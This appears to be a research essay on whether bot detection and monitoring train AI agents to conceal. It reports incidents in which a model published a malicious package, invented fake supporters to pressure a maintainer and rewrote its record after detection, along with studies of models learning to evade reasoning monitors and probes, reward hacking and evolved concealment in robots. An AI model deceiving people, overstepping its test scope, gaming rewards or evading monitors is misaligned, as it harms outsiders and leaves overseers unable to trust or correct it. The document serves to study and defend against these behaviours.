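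The formality reading seems the best of the three for the ordinary checkbox, because it matches what the site does with the click. It doesn't apply when a hotel clerk asks in a chat window, "Are you a real person?", because the clerk will read the answer and act on it. By this reasoning, GPT-4's reply to the TaskRabbit worker was a lie, but ChatGPT Agent's tick in July 2025 probably wasn't.

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, provide some evidence that agents also readily treat human verification as one more step in the task. They built a check that looks to an agent like a CAPTCHA but consists of multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as "Choose one African animal." They tried it on four widely used agents, each running on seven language models, and all 28 combinations completed it. Choosing an animal doesn't amount to claiming to be human, so the result is only weak evidence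 about whether agents lie.

By complying with the check, the agents also revealed which models they ran on. Different models tend to give different answers. When asked for a colour of the rainbow, Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue 20 times out of 20, and DeepSeek V4 Flash red. Thirty answers were enough to identify the model behind an agent 99.7% of the time, and a hostile site could use this to choose an attack that works on that model. An agent that had stopped at the check would not have revealed its model this way. Some agents do stop, as Comet and Claude for Chrome did in earlier tests, so an agent's behaviour at a check depends on the product and on what the check looks like.

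Developers' rules cover conversations better than checkboxes. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when an operator has given it a different persona. That rules out GPT-4's answer to the TaskRabbit worker, but nobody is sincerely asking at a checkbox. OpenAI's rule that its Operator agent should leave CAPTCHAs to the user avoids the problem, because a person then ticks the box, but it interrupts the task. Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model, through training or a filter that customers can't remove, because a customer can easily leave an "AI assistant" label off a web page. Disclosure laws, where they apply, mostly don't specify how to disclose.

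### An account on the real internet

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI each reported that Claude Mythos 5 had misled real websites or people without anyone telling it to. Both cases happened in hacking tests, in which the model had to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. The tests ran without the filters that normally block such work.

Anthropic told Mythos 5 in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the real internet open. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which required an account. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model went to "extensive lengths" to open one and eventually succeeded. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, about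 an hour after it appeared. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the bot protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an actual attack and not okay. The protection was meant to stop bots, but it also gave the model good evidence that it was dealing with real people. One step later, the model decided that it was probably in a simulation after all, and carried on.

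Whether the model deceived anyone depends partly on whether it believed this. In July, Anthropic thought it did and described the incident as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and called the model's reasoning biased. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases.

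Its behaviour also depended little on what it said it believed. The researchers replayed the moment just before it committed to the plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way. Only a flat statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. These results fit a model that gives too much weight to finishing its task, an explanation that doesn't involve bot detection.

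Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, though some of its answers look suspicious. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question was labelled as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and 13% otherwise. When researchers pointed out that it had just admitted some risk and asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions 7% of the time. Tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak hints of doubts that it hadn't written down. This looks more like rationalisation than a plan to deceive, but the reasoning would still have misled a monitor that Anthropic tested. The monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed this incident because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake.

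### Invented supporters

In AISI's test, the model went further and deceived people directly. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the models to avoid contacting outsiders. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs in late July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces the Mythos 5 actions to nine of that model's 43 runs.

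In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

Nobody had told the model to deceive or given it a human character to play. According to AISI, it kept looking for ways to complete a hard task, and some of these involved lying to people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led it to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But it also overstepped in other runs where it had everything it needed.

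Here too the model wrote as if it were in a simulation, and called the people it was targeting "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this claim by replaying the run without an internet connection. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

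The model's reasons for doubting that the maintainer existed were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Five of the six other models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that real people would be harmed. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also created false identities in entirely simulated tests.

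If Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, its attack on the maintainer would be less culpable, but inventing supporters would still be dishonest. Their messages could work only if the maintainer, real or simulated, took them for independent people, and Mythos 5 knew it had created them. By this report's definitions, this is the clearest case so far of deception by the model itself.

Checks shaped this deception in two ways. First, the project required a reviewer's approval before accepting code, so the model invented supporters to get it. This requirement was a check on the code, not on whether the contributor was human, and it didn't give the model its aim. Second, the model later responded more directly to detection. When a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. The Record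 adds that the model called the malicious content an accident and arranged more false endorsements, timed to look like independent feedback. The model had also used an anonymity network to get round some of GitHub's restrictions, and this disguise set off AISI's alarm.

So detection can lead a model to conceal things it was not instructed to conceal. Järviniemi and colleagues could measure how much detection contributes by replaying the run with and without the public accusation and counting how often the model rewrites its history. But a model's reaction to being caught in a single run does not involve selection.

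One detail of the AISI case comes a little closer to selection. An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Something useful for deception could therefore pass from one run to the next without a developer choosing it, although the model's weights stayed the same and nothing suggests that successful disguises spread further than failed ones. Training could make successful disguises more common by rewarding whatever gets past a check. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training data for the source of the model's biased reasoning, it found examples of such reasoning, but they didn't become more frequent during training, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause.

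## Robots and digital organisms that evolved to conceal

In systems much simpler than Mythos 5, researchers can follow selection from one generation to the next, then repeat the experiment with one condition changed. Some of these experiments have produced concealment that the researchers had not asked for.

### Robots competing for food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated small robots that foraged in groups of ten. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only when it got very close. It gained points for time at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Each robot could also switch on, without penalty, a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others might be pushed out.

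A network of 30 connections linked each robot's sensors to its tracks and its light. The robot's genes set the strength of each connection, which was random in the first generation. In the basic version, the researchers took the 200 highest-scoring robots out of 1,000, mixed and mutated their genes, and made the next 1,000 from them. Robots did not directly gain or lose points for using their lights. The researchers continued for 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times.

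When the robots in a group were unrelated, they evolved to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs they also tended to approach blue light, so the signal drew competitors away from the food. These groups scored lower than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. Approaching blue light probably helped robots find food at first, because early robots lit up at random and more of them gathered at the food than anywhere else.

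In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tracked how the robots' use of light changed over generations. The robots started by lighting up about half the time, wherever they were. As more of them found the food and stayed there, blue light became a better guide to it, peaking in generation 16. Robots that lit up at the food then attracted crowds and scored worse. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. By the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, and the average robot lit up there only 13% of the time. In a comparison experiment, the researchers made every robot flash at random throughout, and blue light remained a better guide to the food.

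Signalling never vanished, though, and 11.2% of the robots still lit up more than half the time they were near the food. Mitri and colleagues explain that the pressure to stay dark weakened as more robots stayed dark near the food. Once blue light revealed little about the food, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up there lost less. Mutations kept producing such robots, and selection was too weak to remove them all. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold, signalling near the food fell by a third. The direct evidence that selection weakened is less strong, since the expected correlation was small and statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 runs.

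The same competition produced robots that only withheld information, by staying dark at the food, and robots that could mislead the others, by lighting up elsewhere.

### Relatives and shared scores

Floreano and colleagues also made some groups out of ten identical robots, and in some runs they selected the best groups instead of the best individuals. Either change was enough to make the light useful. In the runs with both changes, robots in 12 of the 20 populations lit up near the food and were attracted to blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light.

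Relatedness matters because selection acts on genes. A robot that guides its clone to the food may lose its own place there, but the clone carries the same genes into the next generation. When the researchers selected whole groups, a robot gained from the scores of its neighbours, even unrelated ones. A later paper, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), tested five levels of relatedness and found that signals became more reliable as relatedness rose.

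That experiment also included populations that were blind to blue light. Their lights could still evolve, but no other robot could react to them. Among unrelated robots, the light was a less reliable guide to the food in sighted populations than in blind ones. The two sets of populations differed only in whether other robots could use the information, so being observed by competitors made concealment advantageous. Most of the evidence on web bots lacks this kind of comparison.

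The robots became honest towards members of their own group, who shared the benefit. A company's agents share no score with the websites they visit, so if sites judged those agents as a group, the agents might only become better at helping one another get in. Judging them together would encourage honesty towards sites only if one agent's disguise made all the others lose access.

### Organisms that played dead

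Charles Ofria of Michigan State University worked with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so multiply faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and to keep improvements in copying speed from confusing the result. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), he set his system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

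Copying speeds held steady for a while and then started rising. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves, so they seemed not to multiply. The test almost certainly selected for this response, because not reproducing has no other obvious benefit for an organism.

Ofria then tested organisms with the same random mix of inputs that they met in their normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose gradually because organisms had begun to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could multiply faster afterwards.

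Faster reproduction can more than make up for the mutants lost in this gamble. Suppose 100 such mutants face the test, 50 survive, and the survivors multiply 1.5 times as fast as their rivals. Relative to those rivals, the survivors are equivalent to 75 organisms after one round and about 113 after two, which is more than the original 100. Exact copies of them face no further test, because only a mutation triggers one.

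The method that finally worked tracked copying speed along each family line and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer escape detection by copying slowly in a test and quickly elsewhere, because the system now judged them in the environment where copying faster gave them an advantage. A ticket site does something similar if it monitors what accounts buy instead of relying on a CAPTCHA at the entrance. Even if a bot passes the CAPTCHA, it can't buy 500 tickets without exceeding the two that an ordinary customer buys.

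Ofria's organisms evolved the kind of response that 3ve's programmers wrote into their software. It is unclear from this story how often such responses evolve. The story is one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions, partly because they were surprising, and it lacks the measurements that the robot studies provide.

### Why mimicry limits itself

Some harmless flies look like wasps, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave them alone. If the flies become very common, a bird that attacks a striped insect will usually get a meal, and the stripes stop protecting both flies and wasps. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* explains that mimicry becomes less effective as mimics become more common relative to the species they copy.

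*Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports 18 years of data on harmless sea snakes near New Caledonia. Each of three colour forms gained more new members when it was unusually rare and fewer when it was unusually common. Mimicry could explain this, but other kinds of selection can also favour rare forms.

The limit emerged on its own in an experiment with digital organisms. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, let predators and prey evolve together for about 4,200 generations. Half the prey were born poisonous, a quarter were harmless, and a quarter were harmless but could evolve to change their appearance. When the poison was strong, predators evolved to avoid poisonous prey, and many of the changeable prey then evolved to look poisonous. The share that did so levelled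 off below 100%, and was higher when the poison was stronger. Predators kept avoiding prey that looked poisonous because eating a poisonous one did them too much harm. Even when predators could identify mimics nine times out of ten, mimicry at the higher poison levels was still roughly a third as common as when the disguise was perfect.

In the simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, protection depended on the number of models regardless of the number of mimics, whereas other work ties the limit to the ratio of mimics to models. This could matter online, where bots add to human visitors without replacing them.

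A deceiver can also get round the limit by changing its signal. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls to scare other animals away from food, which it then steals. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, played three alarm calls in a row to pied babblers, one of its victims. The babblers reacted less to the third call when all three were the same, but not when the third was different. In the wild, drongos changed their call in 74% of repeated attempts on the same target, and were more likely to do so after a failed attempt.

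Flower and colleagues suggest that victims could respond by judging the caller instead of the call. Siberian jays seem to do this. Neighbouring jays give false hawk alarms about every five days, while a jay meets a real perched hawk about once every eight and a half months. In playback experiments, Cunha and Griesser (2021, *Who do you trust?*) found that breeding birds took an average of 0.3 seconds to flee when the caller was a former group member and 9 seconds when it was a stranger. They trusted neighbours no more than strangers. Alarm calls can therefore stay useful to jays even though many callers abuse them.

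### What this predicts for bots that pose as people

Online, people are the model and disguised bots are the mimics. The earlier calculation, in which disguised agents took over the market, assumed that sites would keep serving all of them. If mimicry online also works less well as mimics become more common, sites should serve a smaller share of disguised agents as their numbers grow, because looking human will no longer be good evidence of being human.

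How soon a site stops trusting appearances depends on what its mistakes cost. Let m be the share of bots among visitors that look human, b the cost of serving a bot, and p the cost of turning away a person. Refusing all these visitors pays when

m·b > (1 − m)·p, or m > p ÷ (p + b)

If a shop loses $1 by turning away a customer and 10 cents by serving a bot, it should keep serving visitors who look human until 91% of them are bots. A ticket seller that also loses $1 per customer turned away, but $4 per bot served, should stop at 20%. More valuable customers leave room for more bots because the seller loses more by turning a customer away, just as stronger poison in a species leaves room for more mimics of it.

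A site can usually add another check instead of trusting or refusing everybody. If a puzzle drives away one customer in twenty, it costs the shop an average of 5 cents per person. A puzzle that stopped every bot would be worth using once bots made up more than 33% of visitors. Predators may do something similar. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues, 2022) tested whether birds start tasting prey when warning colours become unreliable.

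The limit should therefore restrain any one disguise more than disguise in general. Bot operators can switch browser names or rent new addresses, much as drongos switch calls, and detectors change too. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes predator and prey robots that evolved against each other and went through a series of short-lived tactics. Sites might do better to copy the jays and judge visitors by their record, as reCAPTCHA v3 seems to do when it favours long-used accounts.

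Disguised bots would inconvenience people when a site responds by giving every visitor more puzzles. Mimicry can harm the animals being mimicked in a similar way. In *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, lizards that had learned to avoid one kind of ant began eating it again after they ate its harmless mimics.

But the limit works only if the deceived party finds out. A bird that eats a fly disguised as a wasp learns its mistake at once, while a site may never learn that a well-disguised visitor was a bot. A restaurant has little reason to suspect an agent that books a table, because the agent brings it a real customer. If serving the agent doesn't harm the restaurant, b is zero, and even a very large number of disguised agents gives it no reason to stop trusting them. The limit should therefore be strongest against ticket bots and weakest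 against agents that behave like good customers.

### Concealment without intent

A robot with 30 connections doesn't know what its competitors believe, and Ofria's organisms didn't understand that they were in a test. Concealment could evolve anyway because some variants did better when they hid. Developers therefore can't rule out concealment by showing that nobody intended it, that a system is too simple to plan it, or that the scoring doesn't measure hiding. The robots evolved to conceal even though their score counted only food and poison.

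The comparison with AI agents is weaker in other ways. These systems had no language, so nobody could tell them to be honest or ask them what they were doing. They found each trick through random mutation, while a language model has been trained on many descriptions of people lying and might need much less selection to start deceiving. No developer chose the robots' signals or the organisms' response to the test, whereas bot makers can add a disguise on purpose, or find and remove one they didn't want. Training a language model also adjusts one set of weights toward higher reward, instead of breeding from the best of a thousand random variants.

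The evolved tricks also worked only against particular tests. Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves when they met certain inputs, but this no longer protected them once he varied the inputs. They needed further mutations and selection to get past the new test. A language model that has learned to hide from one check might hide from another without further training, because it can recognise from a description that the two situations are alike.

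## Language models trained against monitors

A monitor is a system that those responsible for a model use to check its outputs, reasoning or internal activity for misbehaviour. Some developers only read the monitor's reports, while others let its verdicts affect training. Since 2025, several research teams have included those verdicts in the training reward. Some of their models learned to evade the monitor, and others became more honest. None of these experiments used websites, but they are the closest tests so far of whether detection can train concealment into a model's weights.

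### Watching and rewarding

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored better. If the task is to write code that passes a set of tests, the model can solve the problem or exploit a flaw in the tests. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

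If a monitor flags cheating but doesn't change the training score, a cheat that it catches scores the same as one that it misses. Training may make cheating more common, but it doesn't favour hidden cheating over open cheating. The flags also show the developer that the tests have a flaw, which the developer can fix.

If the developer deducts points for every alarm, cheats that the monitor catches score badly, but honest solutions and cheats that it misses both still score well. The model can therefore avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. Training will reinforce whichever the model does more often and gets higher scores for.

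Monitoring can also select for deception if a developer discards every model that sets off the monitor and then trains another. The model that finally passes may be honest, or it may be one whose deception the monitor can't detect. Ofria's organisms evolved to play dead under a filter of this kind. But choosing among a few finished models applies much less pressure than scoring every attempt during training. In one of the experiments below, a single training run scored about 100,000 attempts.

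### Penalties that led to evasion

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2025, reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers trained a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on coding tasks where it could cheat on the tests. A second language model read the reasoning, and the researchers lowered the reward when it found a plan to cheat. According to a summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), the reasoning then changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. Some of the cheating continued, but the reasoning showed less intent to cheat and so became less useful to the developer.

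Cundy and Gleave studied detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. They wrote 65,000 short scenarios in which a model has information it might have reason to hide. In one, an app has shown unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers trained a lie detector on a small part of the data and used it to help score the rest. A missed lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a caught lie −1. These scores represent the preferences of human raters who favor a reassuring lie unless something warns them.

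If the detector caught a share t of lies at random, the average lie would earn

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if t is below one third. In the experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning switched to lying while the catch rate was still much higher than that. When the detector caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of the lies in the data, more than 85% of the trained models' answers were deceptive, and nearly all of these got past the detector.

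The likely explanation is that a real detector misses particular kinds of lie rather than missing lies at random. A model that makes many attempts can find those kinds and then produce little else. The detector's catch rate on lies written before training is therefore a poor guide to its catch rate on the lies the model tells afterwards.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this idea with artificial monitors. They trained a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole in the tests. For some runs, they made monitors by taking the correct verdicts on the model's answers and reversing a random 10% or 30% of them, so their errors had no pattern for the model to learn. These monitors did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

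The scoring in this experiment shows why a monitor with random errors can work. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and an alarm cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns 3.5 points when the monitor misses it and 0.5 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time, which is worth 1.55 points on average, or 1.25 after the cost of false alarms. Honesty pays better. If s is the share of problems that honest attempts solve, the two strategies earn the same when the monitor's accuracy is

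1 − s/2

When honest work succeeds 35% of the time, it gets more reward than cheating only if the monitor is right more than 82.5% of the time. If honest work succeeds 50% of the time, that threshold falls to 75%. Easier problems also reduced cheating in runs without a monitor. All the runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on easy ones.

Most of the runs against real monitors still ended in cheating. Some monitors were language models that judged the answers, and others were probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity. The researchers ran the same probe on the same text in the original model and in the trained one. The scores were lower in the trained model, so training had changed the internal activity that the probe measures. This also happened in runs where a better probe had kept cheating low. A model can therefore learn to evade a monitor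 without misbehaving much during training.

Light penalties didn't stop the cheating, and although heavy ones stopped more of it, they also increased how much training rewarded the model for escaping the probe. With the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs produced a model that gave almost nothing but wrong answers. Similarly, bot makers who would lose more by being caught have more reason to buy a better disguise.

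### Training that made models more honest

The same experiments also produced honest models. When Cundy and Gleave used a detector that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers. With a weaker detector, lying still fell towards zero if training strongly penalised the model for drifting from an honest starting version. Training on a fixed set of answers, instead of the model's own attempts, kept the rate of lying below 25% when the detector caught a realistic share of lies. This method gives the model fewer chances to find a lie that the detector misses.

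Wong and colleagues got good results after they chose easier problems, stronger judges and more sensitive alarms. In a medical chat task, where the flawed reward favoured agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, their best monitors reduced this agreement to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In a biography-writing task, a better judge lowered the rate of reward hacking by 86 percentage points, while the best probe lowered it by only 9. They conclude that monitoring can't replace careful task design.

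A detector of a model's internal activity can also supply the training reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to find claims that a model had probably made up, and rewarded the model for retracting or correcting them. The finished system produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model inventing less, and the rest depended on corrections it made while the probes were still running. During training, the probes that set the reward read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't alter the activity they measured, though it could still have learned to write text that they misclassified.

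Another approach rewards a model for reasoning that helps predict what it will do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, have a model answer the same prompt several times. Apart from an adjustment for length, each answer earns a bonus of

log [P(answer, given its own reasoning) ÷ average P(answer, given each attempt's reasoning)]

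If the reasoning reveals nothing about the answer, the answer is equally likely after any attempt's reasoning, so the ratio is 1 and the bonus is zero. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the bonus is log 4, or about 1.4. Calculating the bonus doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't learn from it what any particular monitor looks for.

The researchers tried this on hard mathematics problems with a scoring flaw that accepted any negative number as correct. They also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. Without the bonus, the model kept using the flaw but learned to write reasoning that looked genuine. The bonus prevented most of this concealment and reduced cheating.

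A later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the method could undo concealment that a model had already learned. The researchers first trained a model to cheat on coding tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before they applied the method and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. With a version of the method that restricted the model's behaviour less, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

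### Uninformative reasoning without a monitor

A model's reasoning can stop being useful to a monitor even if no monitor takes part in training. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models broke the instructions in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for copies trained with a correct reward. A monitor reading the wrongly rewarded models' reasoning flagged only 18% of their violations. In the word-limit task, these models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that length.

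This result serves as a control, like a group of bots that nobody tries to block. If a model's reasoning becomes uninformative when researchers train it against a monitor, the monitor may be only part of the cause, or not a cause at all. Nothing in this training rewarded fooling anybody, so by the definition used for bots, the reasoning that misled the monitor is closer to an accidental false impression than to deception.

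Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had another language model study the answers and their rewards and describe what kind of answer earned a high reward. They then trained new copies with this description in some of the prompts. The monitor's catch rate rose from 18% to 85%, though the models broke the instructions almost as often as before. On one task, the remedy also made the monitor flag correctly trained models more often.

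### How far a narrow habit spreads

Bot detection can affect a model's general honesty only if habits learned in one kind of task carry over to others. Researchers have found that bad habits can carry over. When they trained models further on code with hidden security flaws, the models also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the researchers who discovered the effect also presented the same code as material for a security course, and the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code alone therefore couldn't have caused the spread.

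One explanation is that the training strengthens a general character that the model could already play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that was present before the harmful training and grew stronger with each of four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking the pattern during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

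Training a model on a narrow bad habit can also make it less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Meta's Llama model trained on risky financial advice. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, while its rate of openly misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, so one narrow habit can affect different kinds of behaviour by very different amounts. The rates are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that they shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why the habits spread.

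In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could spread in a similar way. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Once it had learned to cheat, the model also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developer's aims. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, the broader misbehaviour fell sharply, even though the model still learned to cheat.

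Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. If an instruction permits the cheating, a model that cheats isn't breaking a rule, so the training does less to reinforce a general habit of breaking rules. Anthropic has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

The technique has limits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models cheated almost every time in training, when an instruction permitted it, and almost never after the instruction was removed. The models may have learned to cheat only when they see a certain kind of prompt, so the habit could remain in their weights. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that part of the effect comes from training with any fixed prompt, whatever its content, and that similar sentences can later trigger the bad behaviour even if they mean the opposite.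 Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

Attempts to reproduce the spread from reward hacking to wider misbehaviour in openly available models have had mixed results. In some, the models cheated reliably but misbehaved only a little more widely, and the amount varied from run to run. In others, the models learned many ways to cheat and used some of them on new coding tasks, but showed almost no misbehaviour elsewhere. These models, unlike those in Anthropic's study, had not first read documents describing the cheats, which might explain the difference. The results suggest that a model that learns to exploit its scoring doesn't always become dishonest in general.

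### From bot detection to oversight

Bot detection could teach a model to deceive its overseers only if its training reward depended on whether it was detected, the model itself did the concealing, and the habit carried over from websites to those overseers.

Some developers already reward models for getting past checks. In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Alibaba on simulated CAPTCHAs, rewarding it for each one it passed and giving it extra reward for picking out the relevant parts of the picture. It passed 82.9% of simulated tests and 71% of real ones. *CaptchaArena* (2026) offers another large dataset for training agents on CAPTCHAs. But these puzzles test ability, and a model that correctly counts the dice in a picture isn't concealing anything. The programs that learned to earn good reCAPTCHA scores were trained to resemble people, but they could only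 move a mouse.

A developer could also make detection part of the reward unintentionally, by rewarding an agent for completed bookings on live websites. An agent that practises on copies of websites would meet a bot check only if the developer added one. Developers can also make mistakes in what they grade. Yan and Hewitt cite an OpenAI investigation, published in May 2026, of training runs whose grading had accidentally included a model's reasoning.

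The requirement that the model do the concealing is harder to meet. Outside services do most of the disguising by changing an agent's browser or network address, and training can't reinforce a choice the model doesn't make. The model does choose what it types, whether it attempts a CAPTCHA, and what it says when a hotel clerk asks whether it is a real person. The answer to the clerk is the clearest risk, because an agent that gets more bookings by saying yes is learning to tell a direct lie.

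The least certain part is whether such a habit would carry over to overseers. Wong and colleagues found that evasion learned against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%. Yan and Hewitt also cite a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues reporting that concealment in a model's reasoning can extend to unfamiliar tasks. But Wong's judges all did much the same job on the same kind of answer, while a website's bot check and a developer's monitor have less in common. A model could learn to treat websites as obstacles and still report truthfully to its developer, just as ChatGPT Agent told its user that it was ticking the box.

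A brief search found no experiment that trains web agents in the presence of bot detection and then measures their honesty elsewhere. Researchers could train three copies of an agent on the same practice sites. One copy would face real detection, another would face random refusals at the same rate, and the third would face neither. The random refusals would separate the effect of being detected from the effect of failing more often. Researchers could then ask each copy whether it is human, compare its reports with what it did, and measure how often a monitor catches its mistakes. If only the copy that faced real detection became less honest with its developer, that would be good evidence that deception learned on websites carries over to oversight. A fourth copy could be told that passing as human is allowed on the practice sites, to test whether permission limits the spread.

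Developers can reduce the risk before the result is known. Leaving refused visits out of the training data may not be enough. When Wong and colleagues dropped the answers that a probe had flagged, the model's internal activity no longer shifted to escape the probe, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. An agent trained only on successful visits could likewise learn from the ones where a disguise worked. It would be safer to reward an agent for stopping at a bot check, or for handing over to its user as OpenAI trained Operator to do. Websites could help by serving agents that identify themselves, since training is less likely to discourage honesty when honest agents succeed more often.

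### What a developer can inspect

A website's operator sees some requests, the traits of a browser and perhaps a few minutes of clicking, but can't ask for the agent's instructions or run the visit again. The agent's developer can read its full record, including its written reasoning, and replay the task with one fact changed. With the weights, the developer can also compare the trained model's internal activity with the original's, which is how Wong and colleagues discovered evasion that the model's answers didn't reveal.

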